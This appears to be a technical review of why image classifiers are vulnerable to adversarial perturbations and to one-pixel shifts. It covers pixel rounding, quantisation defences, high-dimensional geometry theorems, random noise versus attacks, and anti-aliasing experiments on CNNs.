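A length of 7.5 is large compared with the usual attack budgets. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 32 rows and three colour channels, moving the same edge by one pixel produces a change of length 4.9, almost ten times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. In a colour picture 224 pixels on a side, the change has length 13. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) attacks pictures of this size with an L2 budget of 5. An even smaller movement is enough to exceed the usual L∞ budget of 4/255, about a thirtieth of a pixel.

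These budgets are conventions. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call the single budget of current benchmarks arbitrary and show that rankings depend on it. When they varied the L∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten models in the ranking moved by at least two places. Comparing the shift with the size at which attacks start to work is more informative. Some researchers report this size as the median perturbation, the budget at which half of the attacks succeed (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024, *AttackBench*).

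*What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) measured how an attack's success rate rises with the size of the change it makes, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The attacked pictures were valid image files, with whole-number values from 0 to 255. Against ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, even the one-step attack succeeded on more than 90% of pictures with a root-mean-square change of half a level. For a colour picture 299 pixels on a side, that change has an L2 length of about 1.0. The table compares this length with that of the moving edge in a picture of the same size.

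| Change to a 299-pixel colour picture | L2 length |
|---|---|
| One-step attack on ResNet-50, over 90% success (Bonnet and colleagues) | 1.0 |
| Edge moves by a tenth of a pixel | 1.5 |
| Edge moves by one pixel | 15 |
| Edge moves by four pixels | 30 |

This idealised edge is sharp and as tall as the picture, but real photographs contain many edges. A one-pixel shift can easily move an image ten times as far in pixel space as an attack that nearly always works, yet most shifts don't change the label. Even the small transformer XCiT-Nano keeps the same label under about five in six random shifts. A network's output must therefore change much less, over the same distance, in the directions that shifts move an image than in the directions that attackers find.

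Bonnet and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and show some of the worst cases. A change of 0.32 levels per value was enough for the ordinary network to label a street sign a "doormat", but changing the trained network's label took 6.91 levels. For a baseball and a zebra, it took 9.68 and 8.79. These three perturbations have L2 lengths of about 14 to 20, similar to that of moving the edge by one or two pixels, but unlike the shift, they are plainly visible.

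### Rounding is a true jump, but a small one

Rounding to 256 levels is the only step in the recording that jumps. If the brightness at a pixel is exactly halfway between two levels, an arbitrarily small change in the light can change the recorded value by 1/255. The rounding error is at most half of that, 1/510, which is a sixteenth of an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an eighth of a budget of 4/255.

As the edge moves in the greyscale picture, rounding makes the pixel values change in small steps instead of smoothly. Moving the edge by one pixel changes a column's values by 127.5 levels, so the file stays the same while the edge moves about 1/128 of a pixel, and then the whole column changes by one level. Each step has an L2 length of about 0.06, compared with 7.5 for the full one-pixel movement.

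Rounding errors are less negligible when added up over a whole picture. In a 299 × 299 colour picture, their typical L2 length is about 0.6, more than half the length of the attack on ResNet-50. Changing each value by one level is also enough to mislead a network if an attacker chooses the signs. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, a single attack step of one level reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet network from 94.5% to 27.5%. Rounding errors are mostly harmless because their signs are unrelated to the network, so most of their effect cancels. They can still change how the network classifies a picture that was already close to the boundary, so rounding may cause a little jitter, but it is unlikely to cause the wide swings in the golf ball's probability.

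### Attacks that disappear when saved

Saving an attacked image rounds its pixel values, which can erase the attack, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, expected this effect to be slight. They rounded every attacked image before counting it as a success, and where rounding undid the attack, they restored it by changing one pixel at a time. They also noted that rounding barely affects a one-step attack that changes pixel values by 10% of the full range, but matters more for their own attack, which makes much smaller changes.

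*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* tested 20 public attack tools with their default settings and found that rounding did much more damage, reducing the success rate of 14 of them. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the public version of one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks fell from 100% to 10%, and DeepFool, which also looks for very small perturbations, fell from 100% to 23%. The basic iterative method stayed at 100% because it moves each pixel by whole levels. A different software package's version of this method shrinks the perturbation afterwards by default until it only just works, and rounding undid about 90% of that version's successes.

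Bonnet and colleagues explain why rounding weakens the smallest attacks most. Suppose an attack changes every value by the same amount ε, measured in levels. Rounding restores the original picture exactly if ε is below 0.5, but enlarges every change to a full level if ε is between 0.5 and 1. For perturbations spread randomly over a 299-pixel colour picture, they calculate that rounding shortens the perturbation when its root-mean-square size is below about 0.28 levels. Attackers who find smaller perturbations are therefore more likely to lose them when the picture is saved in the ordinary way.

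The attacker can avoid this by choosing how to round. Bonnet and colleagues' method rounds each value up or down to the next whole level. It chooses between them using the network's gradient, which gives the effect of each value on the score, to balance helping the attack against adding distortion. A search that calls the network at most 18 times finds the right balance. The results were about as good as those of the unrounded attacks, and better for the one-step attack. Whole-level changes can still produce a root-mean-square change of only half a level, if a quarter of the values move by one level and the rest stay the same.

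In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found that saving attacked pictures with whole-number pixel values weakened the attacks considerably. This matters especially when an attacker prepares a picture on one network and sends the file to another. In tests with ten models and fourteen attacks, their gradient-guided rounding preserved attacks better than rounding to the nearest level, always rounding down or always rounding up.

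*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* describes an attack that searches only through whole-number changes to pixel values, using the classifier's output probabilities but no knowledge of its internals. It succeeded on close to 100% of pictures. In one case, the classifier labelled a flamingo a "hook" after 388 rounds of the search, though the picture looked unchanged. Adversarial perturbations can therefore be made entirely from values that an image file can store. Rounding hinders attacks that ignore it but has little effect on those that account for it, and the jump it introduces in pixel values doesn't help the attacker in either case.

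### Coarse rounding as a defence

If rounding to 256 levels erases the weakest attacks, rounding to fewer levels might erase stronger ones. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* tests this on several image datasets, against an attacker who knows about the defence. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack can't get a direction from it. The attack therefore computes the network's output with the real rounding but uses a smooth approximation to find its next step.

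The table gives results for ordinarily trained networks, without retraining on the rounded pictures. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothes.

| Collection and L∞ budget | Levels | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 256 | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| | 2 | 98.76% | 75.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 256 | 91.18% | 0.00% |
| | 2 | 77.18% | 38.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 256 | 95.01% | 4.20% |
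| | 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% |
| | 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 256 | 94.50% | 27.50% |
| | 8 | 88.10% | 30.80% |
| | 2 | 50.80% | 24.40% |

Two levels work well for handwritten digits because most of their pixels are already almost black or almost white. With the boundary at 0.5, a black pixel that an attacker raises by 0.3 still rounds to black. In a typical digit, only about 47 of the 784 pixels were close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push them across it. CIFAR-10 pixels don't cluster this way. Even with a palette of 300 colours chosen to suit the dataset, the attacker had about 300²⁷⁶ possible rounded versions of a typical picture within reach.

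The choice of palette made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the 300 chosen colours kept accuracy at 91.3%, but robust accuracy was only 7.6%. Retraining the network on two-level pictures helped more, giving 46.4% robust accuracy, but accuracy on clean pictures fell by almost 15 points to 80.4%. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), an older study that used rounding to detect attacks, found a similar limit. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 95.68% on simple pictures but 85.80% on those with a richer mix of brightness values.

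The success on digits is partly proven. For most test digits, the researchers could check every rounded version that an attack with a budget of 0.1 could produce, and they certified 96.43% of the digits as safe from any such attack. At 0.3, almost all digits had too many versions to check, and the certified share fell to 4.31%. The 75.39% in the table therefore depends on the attack they used, and a stronger attack might lower it.

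Their example of single-pixel pictures shows most clearly why the defence fails elsewhere. The range from black to white is divided into many narrow bands whose labels alternate between two classes. With too few brightness levels, bands with different labels merge, but with enough levels to keep them apart, the attacker can step from one band to the next. No choice of levels solves this, because the labels alternate so finely.

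Coarse rounding also separates the two failures. Rounding the moving edge to two levels sets its dark side to 0 and its light side to 1. As the edge passes the middle of a column, all 224 pixels in that column switch at once, so an arbitrarily small movement changes the picture by √224, or about 15. The rounding has made a continuous recording discontinuous. This calculation covers only the recording, and a network might learn to ignore the jump. But if the common-cause argument is right, adding large jumps to the recording should make attacks easier, whereas this rounding protects digits from attack.

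Rounding inside the network has a different weakness. According to *Defensive Quantization* (2019), a perturbation that is small at the pixels grows as it passes through the layers until it pushes values from one rounding level to another. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found that networks with rounded internals appeared robust largely because their gradients vanished, and that rescaling their scores during the attack restored the attack's near-perfect success rate.

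### Where the attack enters

An attacker who edits an image file does so after the camera has recorded the image. The perturbation never passes through the averaging that makes a moving edge so steep, so this steepness can't have amplified it. An attack printed on paper does pass through a camera, but there the recording is an obstacle to the attack. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* cites earlier work in which such prints still fooled a classifier through a smartphone camera. At most, the pixel grid helps an attacker by providing many values to change, and this effect of dimension doesn't require a jump.

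Recording a scene as pixels does contribute to prediction jitter when the camera moves. A one-pixel shift that a viewer barely notices makes a large change to the network's input, and the network has to cancel almost all of that change to give a steady prediction. The recording explains the size of the change, but the layers that follow determine whether it is cancelled. Strides in those layers can alias the features, and the change can grow.

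## Theory: why attacks can succeed where nothing jumps

A classifier can be easy to attack without a jump, a steep slope or any sampling, simply because a picture contains so many values. If a picture is a list of k pixel values between 0 and 1, all possible pictures fill a k-dimensional cube. A simple classifier returns "bright" if the values add up to more than k/2 and "dark" otherwise. The boundary between its labels is flat.

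Suppose each value in a picture is random and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The sum then has a standard deviation of √(k/12). The shortest route to the boundary changes every value by the same amount, and a change of L2 length d along this route moves the sum by d√k. The typical (root-mean-square) distance from a picture to the boundary is therefore

√(k/12) ÷ √k = √(1/12) ≈ 0.29,

whatever k is. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has k = 150,528, so a change of length 0.29 alters each value by only 0.00074, about a fifth of one 8-bit step. Two random pictures of this size are about 158 apart. The classifier isn't steep either, because a change of length 1 moves the average brightness by at most 0.0026.

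Ordinary rounding would erase such a change, but the attacker can change about 19% of the values by one whole level each. This change moves the sum just as far and has an L2 length of 0.66.

The example doesn't prove that photographs have tiny margins, because photographs are not random points in the cube. A photograph with an average brightness of 0.4 is about 39 away from this boundary, which is a very large margin.

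### Does higher resolution help?

Turnbull and Čevora list higher resolution among their remedies for instability. Their argument starts with a ball of radius ε around a picture near the boundary. In k dimensions its volume is

π^(k/2) · ε^k / Γ(k/2 + 1),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Shifting, reflecting or rotating the picture gives more balls, but their number grows only like k², while the volume of each shrinks much faster. The total volume goes to zero, so a random picture is very unlikely to land in any of the balls.

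This holds for one picture and its copies, but a boundary has infinitely many points. Turnbull and Čevora acknowledge this and argue that they can still reason from the single ball because the cube's volume is only 1. That doesn't follow, because the region near the flat boundary stays large as k grows, while the ball shrinks to almost nothing. A ball of radius 0.5 fills 79% of the cube when k = 2, 0.25% when k = 10, and about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of it when k = 100. The region within 0.5 of the boundary fills about 91% of the cube when k = 2 and 92% when k = 10 or 100.

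*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tested the effect of resolution on real images. The researchers shrank each picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side and trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution. They measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Between 64 and 400 pixels, this figure for the most robust network fell about 6-fold on photographs of food and more than 20-fold on artificial pictures, where the task was to name the generator that made each one.

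These figures are averages per value, and the number of values rose 39-fold. Multiplying each average by the number of values and taking the square root gives the total L2 length.

| Classifier | L2 length at 64 pixels | L2 length at 400 pixels | Fall in mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, food | 2.0 | 5.2 | 5.6-fold |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, food | 0.41 | 0.91 | 7.8-fold |
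| Ordinary ResNet-50, image generators | 0.29 | 0.16 | 132-fold |
| Flat boundary, random pictures | 0.47 | 0.47 | 39-fold |

Higher resolution clearly didn't make the instability disappear. Attacks needed a smaller change per value to fool every classifier in the table. On the food photographs, the total length of the change needed increased, so these networks did better than the flat boundary, whose distance stays the same. On the generator task, which probably depends on faint cues, attacks became easier by both measures.

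An attacker can force a particular wrong label with little extra change to the image. For the most robust food networks, this took 3.6 times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400.

### Limits that apply to every classifier

Some theorems limit the margin of every classifier. They rely on isoperimetric inequalities, which give the minimum amount a set grows when every point within a given distance of it is added. In high dimensions, even a short distance adds a great deal, so only a small part of a class of images can lie far from the class's boundary.

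Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, apply this to all image files of a given size. They treat each file as a node in a graph and connect two files if they differ in one value. Their theorem covers any class that contains at most half of all files, which every class does except perhaps one. For 224 × 224 colour pictures, it implies that fewer than 1% of the files in such a class keep their label under every change to 633 of the 150,528 values. They also use the total-brightness classifier to show that, for large pictures, no general limit can be much stricter.

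Another of their theorems shows that the L2 limit on robustness gets tighter as images are quantised into more brightness levels. The table gives this limit for 224-pixel colour images, next to the typical distance of a random image from the flat boundary. Fewer than 1% of images in any class the theorem covers are safe from perturbations of the length in the last column.

| Brightness levels | Typical L2 distance to flat boundary | L2 limit for any classifier |
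|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 | 25.2 |
| 256 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.29 | 3.3 |

Rounding therefore protects the classifier here, as coarse rounding did for handwritten digits, because the attacker can't spread a change thinly over all the values.

These theorems imply little about photographs, however. Nearly all possible files look like static, so a class could be vulnerable almost everywhere and still be safe on the rare files that show a recognisable object. The perturbations can also be visible. Dai and Gifford point out that their limits apply to people too, and give the example of line drawings, where a few dark lines on a blank page change a small share of the pixels and give the picture a meaning.

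Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, take the distribution of the data into account. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where an even spread over the whole cube has a density of 1. Suppose also that the classifier gives the class's label to at most half the cube. Then the share of the class that is either misclassified or open to an attack of L2 length ε is at least

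1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The paper's own statement has 2π in the exponent, an error that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects.) For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, the share is at least 99.3%.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the class is more concentrated. Suppose its values are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.95 instead of between 0 and 1. In 150,528 dimensions, this raises U to about e^15,860. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 71, whereas the usual ImageNet budget allows only about 6.

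Real classes are far more concentrated than that. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* estimated each class's volume by fitting a box around it, using at least 30,000 altered copies of its pictures. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average box had the volume of a cube with sides of 0.45 at 32 pixels a side, and 0.05 at 96 pixels. Even at 32 pixels, the guarantee would apply only once the attacker changes values by about half the range from black to white. The theorem therefore can't explain why tiny perturbations work on real networks, but it doesn't show that robust networks are possible either.

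Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubt that dimension is the main cause. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies, and proved that the best achievable margin, measured in L2 distance, then grows b-fold. The larger images are fundamentally no harder to protect, because a classifier can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the original size. Yet networks trained in the ordinary way became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. With adversarial training, the margins roughly doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts, so the extra weakness came from ordinary training.

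Shafahi and colleagues also compared images of digits, 56 pixels on each side, with CIFAR-10. Each digit image has 3,136 values and each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes, but networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to CIFAR-10's greater visual complexity, which spreads its classes out more.

### Many small weights

Another account attributes adversarial vulnerability to how networks are initialised. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) starts with a single neuron that computes a weighted sum of d inputs. Its initial weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the output in a similar range for any d. If an attacker changes every input by ε and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the output changes by about d ·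 ε/√d = ε√d. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel and the output changes by only about ε.

Going from a 32×32 to a 224×224 colour picture thus makes an L∞ attack seven times as effective on such a neuron. The same ε adds up to a longer L2 change when the picture has more values, though the neuron is no steeper per unit of L2 length.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this scaling holds at the start of training for a wide class of deep networks with ReLUs, including convolutional networks with or without strides. To test whether the scaling persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, up to 256 pixels a side, and trained similar networks at each size. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but the effect of an L∞ attack grew with √d. Adversarial training weakened the dependence on size and eventually removed it, though by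 then accuracy had begun to fall.

They also trained networks on real 256-pixel photographs and on shrunken copies. Adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the originals than on the copies, so extra resolution can help when it adds real detail and the training method uses it well.

They found that replacing strided layers with average pooling made the slopes smaller at the start of training, because averaging uses smaller weights than the usual random ones. This complicates any test of aliasing. Anti-aliasing filters are also averages, so they could make a network harder to attack just by reducing its slopes, even if aliasing had nothing to do with the attacks.

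*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial perturbations at any fixed depth and any layer width. A network can therefore be vulnerable before training.

### Useful patterns that are easy to change

Training can also produce small margins because faint patterns are often good evidence for the correct label. Turnbull and Čevora mention work by Ilyas and colleagues on such "fragile" or non-robust features, which match the correct label for an image but not for every slightly altered version of it.

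Suppose 10,000 values average 0.002 above grey in pictures of cats and 0.002 below grey in pictures of dogs, with independent random variation of 0.05 in each value. Each value alone is a poor guide to the class, but the sum of their differences from grey averages +20 for cats and −20 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that checks the sign of this sum is right 99.997% of the time. An attacker who darkens every value by one 8-bit level, about 0.004, moves the average sum for cats from +20 to about −19, so the classifier usually returns "dog".

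The classifier in this example has learned a real difference between cats and dogs, but one spread so thinly that an attacker can reverse it without anyone noticing. None of this depends on sampling, and training only for accuracy does not penalise a classifier for using such a pattern.

Features can also interfere with each other inside a network. If two neurons have to represent three features, the features can't all be independent. The network might place them 120° apart, so that raising one feature by 0.2 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.1 each. With hundreds of overlapping features, an attacker could add faint traces of many unrelated ones, and their small effects on one important reading could add up. This too would happen in a smooth function, without a coarse grid.

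### Why random noise misses the attack

If an image is so close to the boundary, one might expect random noise to carry it across often. Sutton and colleagues, in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, explain why it usually doesn't. They consider a picture at distance ε from a flat boundary and add noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε. In n dimensions, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

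½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, random noise up to ten times as long as the shortest attack succeeds at most once in ten million tries. This is because only one direction leads straight to the boundary, and random noise spreads its length over thousands of other directions.

They extend this to whole classes of data. Let the pictures of each class fill a ball of radius 1, with the centres 2ε apart and a flat boundary halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily if ε is small, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to any plane through its centre. Most pictures are therefore almost exactly ε from the boundary and on the correct side of it.

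With ε = 0.05, 150,528 dimensions and pictures spread evenly through the balls, the theorems of Sutton and colleagues imply that the classifier is almost never wrong, yet an attack of length 0.1 works on almost every picture. Random noise of length 2.5, 25 times as long as the attack, works less than once in four million tries. The score in this model is one coordinate of the picture, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Sutton and colleagues also prove versions of these results for curved boundaries.

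Random noise doesn't reveal the weakness because there is a margin between the classes. If the two classes instead fill half-balls that touch along their flat faces, leaving no gap, random noise flips a fixed share of labels no matter how high the dimension.

Their experiments compared the effects of attacks and random noise on real networks. For the three smaller collections, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each picture that an attack could flip, with each perturbation at most a given multiple of the attack's length. The last two columns give the share of these pictures that at least one random perturbation flipped.

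| Collection | Attack succeeds | Noise up to 5 times as long | Noise up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not measured | 1.4% |

Noise was far less effective than attacks, particularly on ImageNet, which has the most dimensions. But it did better than the flat-boundary formula allows. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 tries with noise ten times the attack's length should have flipped at most about one picture in 5,000, but they flipped 41%.

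The attack searched along only one direction per picture, so it may have missed the shortest route to the boundary, which could explain part of the gap. If the true distance were half what the attack found, a flat boundary would give each random try about a 0.3% chance of success, enough for several successes in 2,000 tries. Curved boundaries could explain the rest. The experiment supports the contrast between noise and attacks, but not the exact rates predicted by the simplest model.

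### Nearness as a rival common cause

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the same geometry to argue that errors in noise and adversarial perturbations are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". It also proposes a common cause, but that cause is the nearness of the decision boundary.

They add Gaussian noise to a picture, so that every value changes independently with standard deviation σ. However many values there are, the noise moves the picture towards a flat boundary by an amount that also has standard deviation σ. If the noise causes an error with probability p, the boundary must therefore be at a distance of

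d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33 and the margin is 0.23. In a 224-pixel colour picture, noise of this strength has a length of about 39, roughly 170 times the margin.

The margin depends only weakly on the error rate. Reducing the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million raises the margin only from 0.23 to 0.48. The formula therefore leads to the same conclusion as Sutton and colleagues, that a network can pass every feasible noise test and still have a boundary very close by.

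Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each picture, they found the noise strength that caused errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. For an ImageNet picture of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. This implies a distance of 0.25, and PGD found that label at 0.19. Another attack, for which any wrong label counted as success, succeeded on the same picture at only 0.024. The fit was worse for a CIFAR-10 example. The stated noise and error rate imply a distance of 0.11, the paper gives a prediction of 0.081, and the attack found an error at 0.159.

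They also apply a theorem that doesn't assume a flat boundary. If noise causes errors with probability p, then at least half of the noisy pictures are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(p) of an error, whatever the boundary's shape. For a given p, the median distance to an error is largest when the boundary is flat. So any network that sometimes fails in noise must have small margins around noisy pictures, though the theorem doesn't cover the clean picture they came from.

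Studies agree less about the effect of training on noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to attack, whereas Sutton and colleagues found little benefit and a large loss of accuracy. The two results are partly compatible because the studies measured vulnerability differently. Sutton and colleagues counted a picture as vulnerable if any attack up to a length of 5 worked, so a modest increase in the margin would barely change their count.

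Nearness also doesn't explain the effect of every ordinary change. Adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. In another test, a network trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on very noisy ones, but only 10% accurate on the same images after compression that a person can hardly see.

A shift also differs from random noise. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel changes a 224-pixel colour picture by a distance of about 13. If that change pointed in a random direction, it would typically move the picture only about 0.03 towards a flat boundary. With a margin of 0.23, it would flip the label about twice in a trillion cases, but XCiT-Nano changes its label in about one in six random shifts. Some of its margins are probably much smaller than 0.23, but small margins alone are very unlikely to produce so much jitter.

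Shifts must therefore point towards the boundary more than random changes do, but the difference can be small. A change of length 13 crosses a margin of 0.23 if it is tilted just one degree from parallel towards the boundary. Such a slight tilt can flip the label because the boundary is close, but the closeness doesn't cause the tilt. Aliasing in the strided layers is one possible cause.

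## Experiments: does removing aliasing stop jitter?

In 2018, Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift changes the label a network gives an image. They tested six trained networks from the Keras and PyTorch libraries on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square from each photograph and resized it to the network's input size, then moved the square by one pixel and cut and resized again. In another, they shrank the whole photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side and placed it on a black background, so that all of it stayed in the frame when they moved it by one pixel.

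| Network | Labels changed, moving crop | Labels changed, small picture on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

Near-ties between two labels can't explain all of this, because the probability of the PyTorch ResNet-50's top label changed by 0.04 on average in the crop test and by 0.086 on the black background.

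To find where the jitter comes from, Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the features at different depths of each network. With features from the early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth as the strides added up. Deep layers also differ from early ones in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that strides cause the jitter. A more direct test compared two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate, but the one without subsampling gave the same label wherever the picture was placed. Removing the strides therefore removes the jitter for small pictures, but networks without strides would need far too much computation for large ones.

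Strides alone don't determine the amount of jitter, though. The two copies of VGG16 have the same design, but on the black background one changed its label 11% of the time and the other 18%. Jitter also depends strongly on how closely a photograph resembles the training set. The three Keras networks hardly ever changed their label for photographs that resembled it closely, but for unusual ones the rate approached 30%, even in the crop test. Training already includes randomly placed crops, so a network can learn to cancel the effect of a shift, but it seems to learn this mainly for the kinds of picture it was trained on.

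### Blurring before sampling

Zhang kept the strides but blurred the feature maps before each one. In an ordinary VGG network, the feature maps before the first downsampling step shifted exactly with the image. After that step, they did so only when the image shifted by a multiple of two pixels, and each further step doubled that number. With the blur, the maps followed the image much more closely at all depths.

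The table gives consistency with the widest blur tested in each setting. The last column is the share of label disagreements that the blur removed.

| Network and pictures | Consistency without blur | With blur | Disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10, trained without shifts | 88.1% | 98.1% | 84% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10, trained with shifts | 96.6% | 98.8% | 65% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 20% |
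| VGG16, ImageNet | 88.5% | 90.2% | 15% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 89.2% | 91.3% | 20% |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | 86.5% | 87.8% | 10% |

Accuracy on ImageNet also rose, by 0.9 points for ResNet-50, even though blurring discards information. Blurring increased consistency more than moving from ResNet-50 to the much deeper ResNet-101, which added only 0.6 points.

The blur helped much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, likely because the tests shifted images differently. The CIFAR-10 tests used circular shifts, while the ImageNet tests moved a crop within a larger picture, which brings in new pixels at the edge. The filters were also narrower on ImageNet. Zhang left the first strided layer of some networks unblurred to save computation, but this is a less likely explanation because VGG16 has no such layer and improved no more than the rest.

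Azulay and Weiss later tested Zhang's blurred networks and reached a less favourable conclusion. When they placed small pictures on a black background, shifting a picture by one pixel still changed the label about 15% of the time. No content crossed the edge of the frame in this test, so something inside the networks still depended on the pixel grid. The networks were still least stable on unusual photographs.

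Training doesn't preserve the blur on its own either, because the training objective doesn't reward a network for keeping it. When Zhang let the network adjust its five-wide blur during training, consistency on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 97.3%.

### Why the nonlinearities alias too

Suppose a perfect filter and a stride of two leave a row of eight values containing one slow wave, cos(2πn/8), which is far below the Nyquist frequency. Shifting the image by one pixel moves the wave by half a step on this coarser grid. The eight values sum to zero in both positions, as the sampling theorem implies, but applying a ReLU makes the sums 2.41 before the shift and 2.61 after it.

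Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, conclude that no amount of blurring before the stride can repair this case. The two rows are always slightly different, and the ReLU cuts them at different places. Chaman and Dokmanić also state a theorem that replacing the ReLU with any whole power of the input above one keeps the totals equal, but this is wrong. It holds for squares, which add up to 4 in both positions here. For a wave with three samples per cycle, however, the cubes add up to 0.75 in one position and −0.75 half a step later, because cubing creates a wave three times as fast, which has the same value at every sample on this grid.

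The alias-free network of Michaeli and colleagues avoids both problems by giving the new frequencies room. It handles each nonlinearity in four steps:

1. Upsample the feature map, computing the values between its grid points.
2. Apply a polynomial, here a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with coefficients that the network learns.
3. Remove every frequency too high for the original grid.
4. Return to the original grid.

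A polynomial of degree two at most doubles the highest frequency, so a fine enough grid can represent the result. If the original grid goes up to frequency B, upsampling by 1.5 is enough. The new grid goes up to 1.5B, so frequencies between 1.5B and 2B fold back to between B and 1.5B, where the filter removes them. No finer grid would be enough for a ReLU, because the new frequencies it creates have no upper limit.

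Michaeli and colleagues built this into ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, one change at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it. All shifts are circular.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| Polynomial instead of the usual nonlinearity | 81.8% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
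| Filter before each stride | 79.0% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Extra nonlinearity before the first filter | 81.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Normalisation per layer instead of per pixel | 80.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Upsampling around each nonlinearity | 81.0% | 100% | 100% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence that aliasing causes jitter under circular shifts. Filtering the strides had left about 3% of labels inconsistent, and this inconsistency disappeared when the researchers also dealt with the aliasing from the nonlinearities.

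Removing aliasing also helps when the shift is chosen to do the most harm. Under the worst of all half-pixel shifts, the baseline's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 73.7%, while the alias-free network's stayed at 81.0%. The alias-free network took about five times as long to train (418 hours instead of 84) and needed more than six times as much computing time per image.

### Choosing the grid from the picture

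Chaman and Dokmanić found a way to stop whole-pixel jitter without removing any aliasing. A stride of two can keep either the even or the odd positions of a row, and ordinary networks always keep the same set. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps whichever set has the larger sum of squares.

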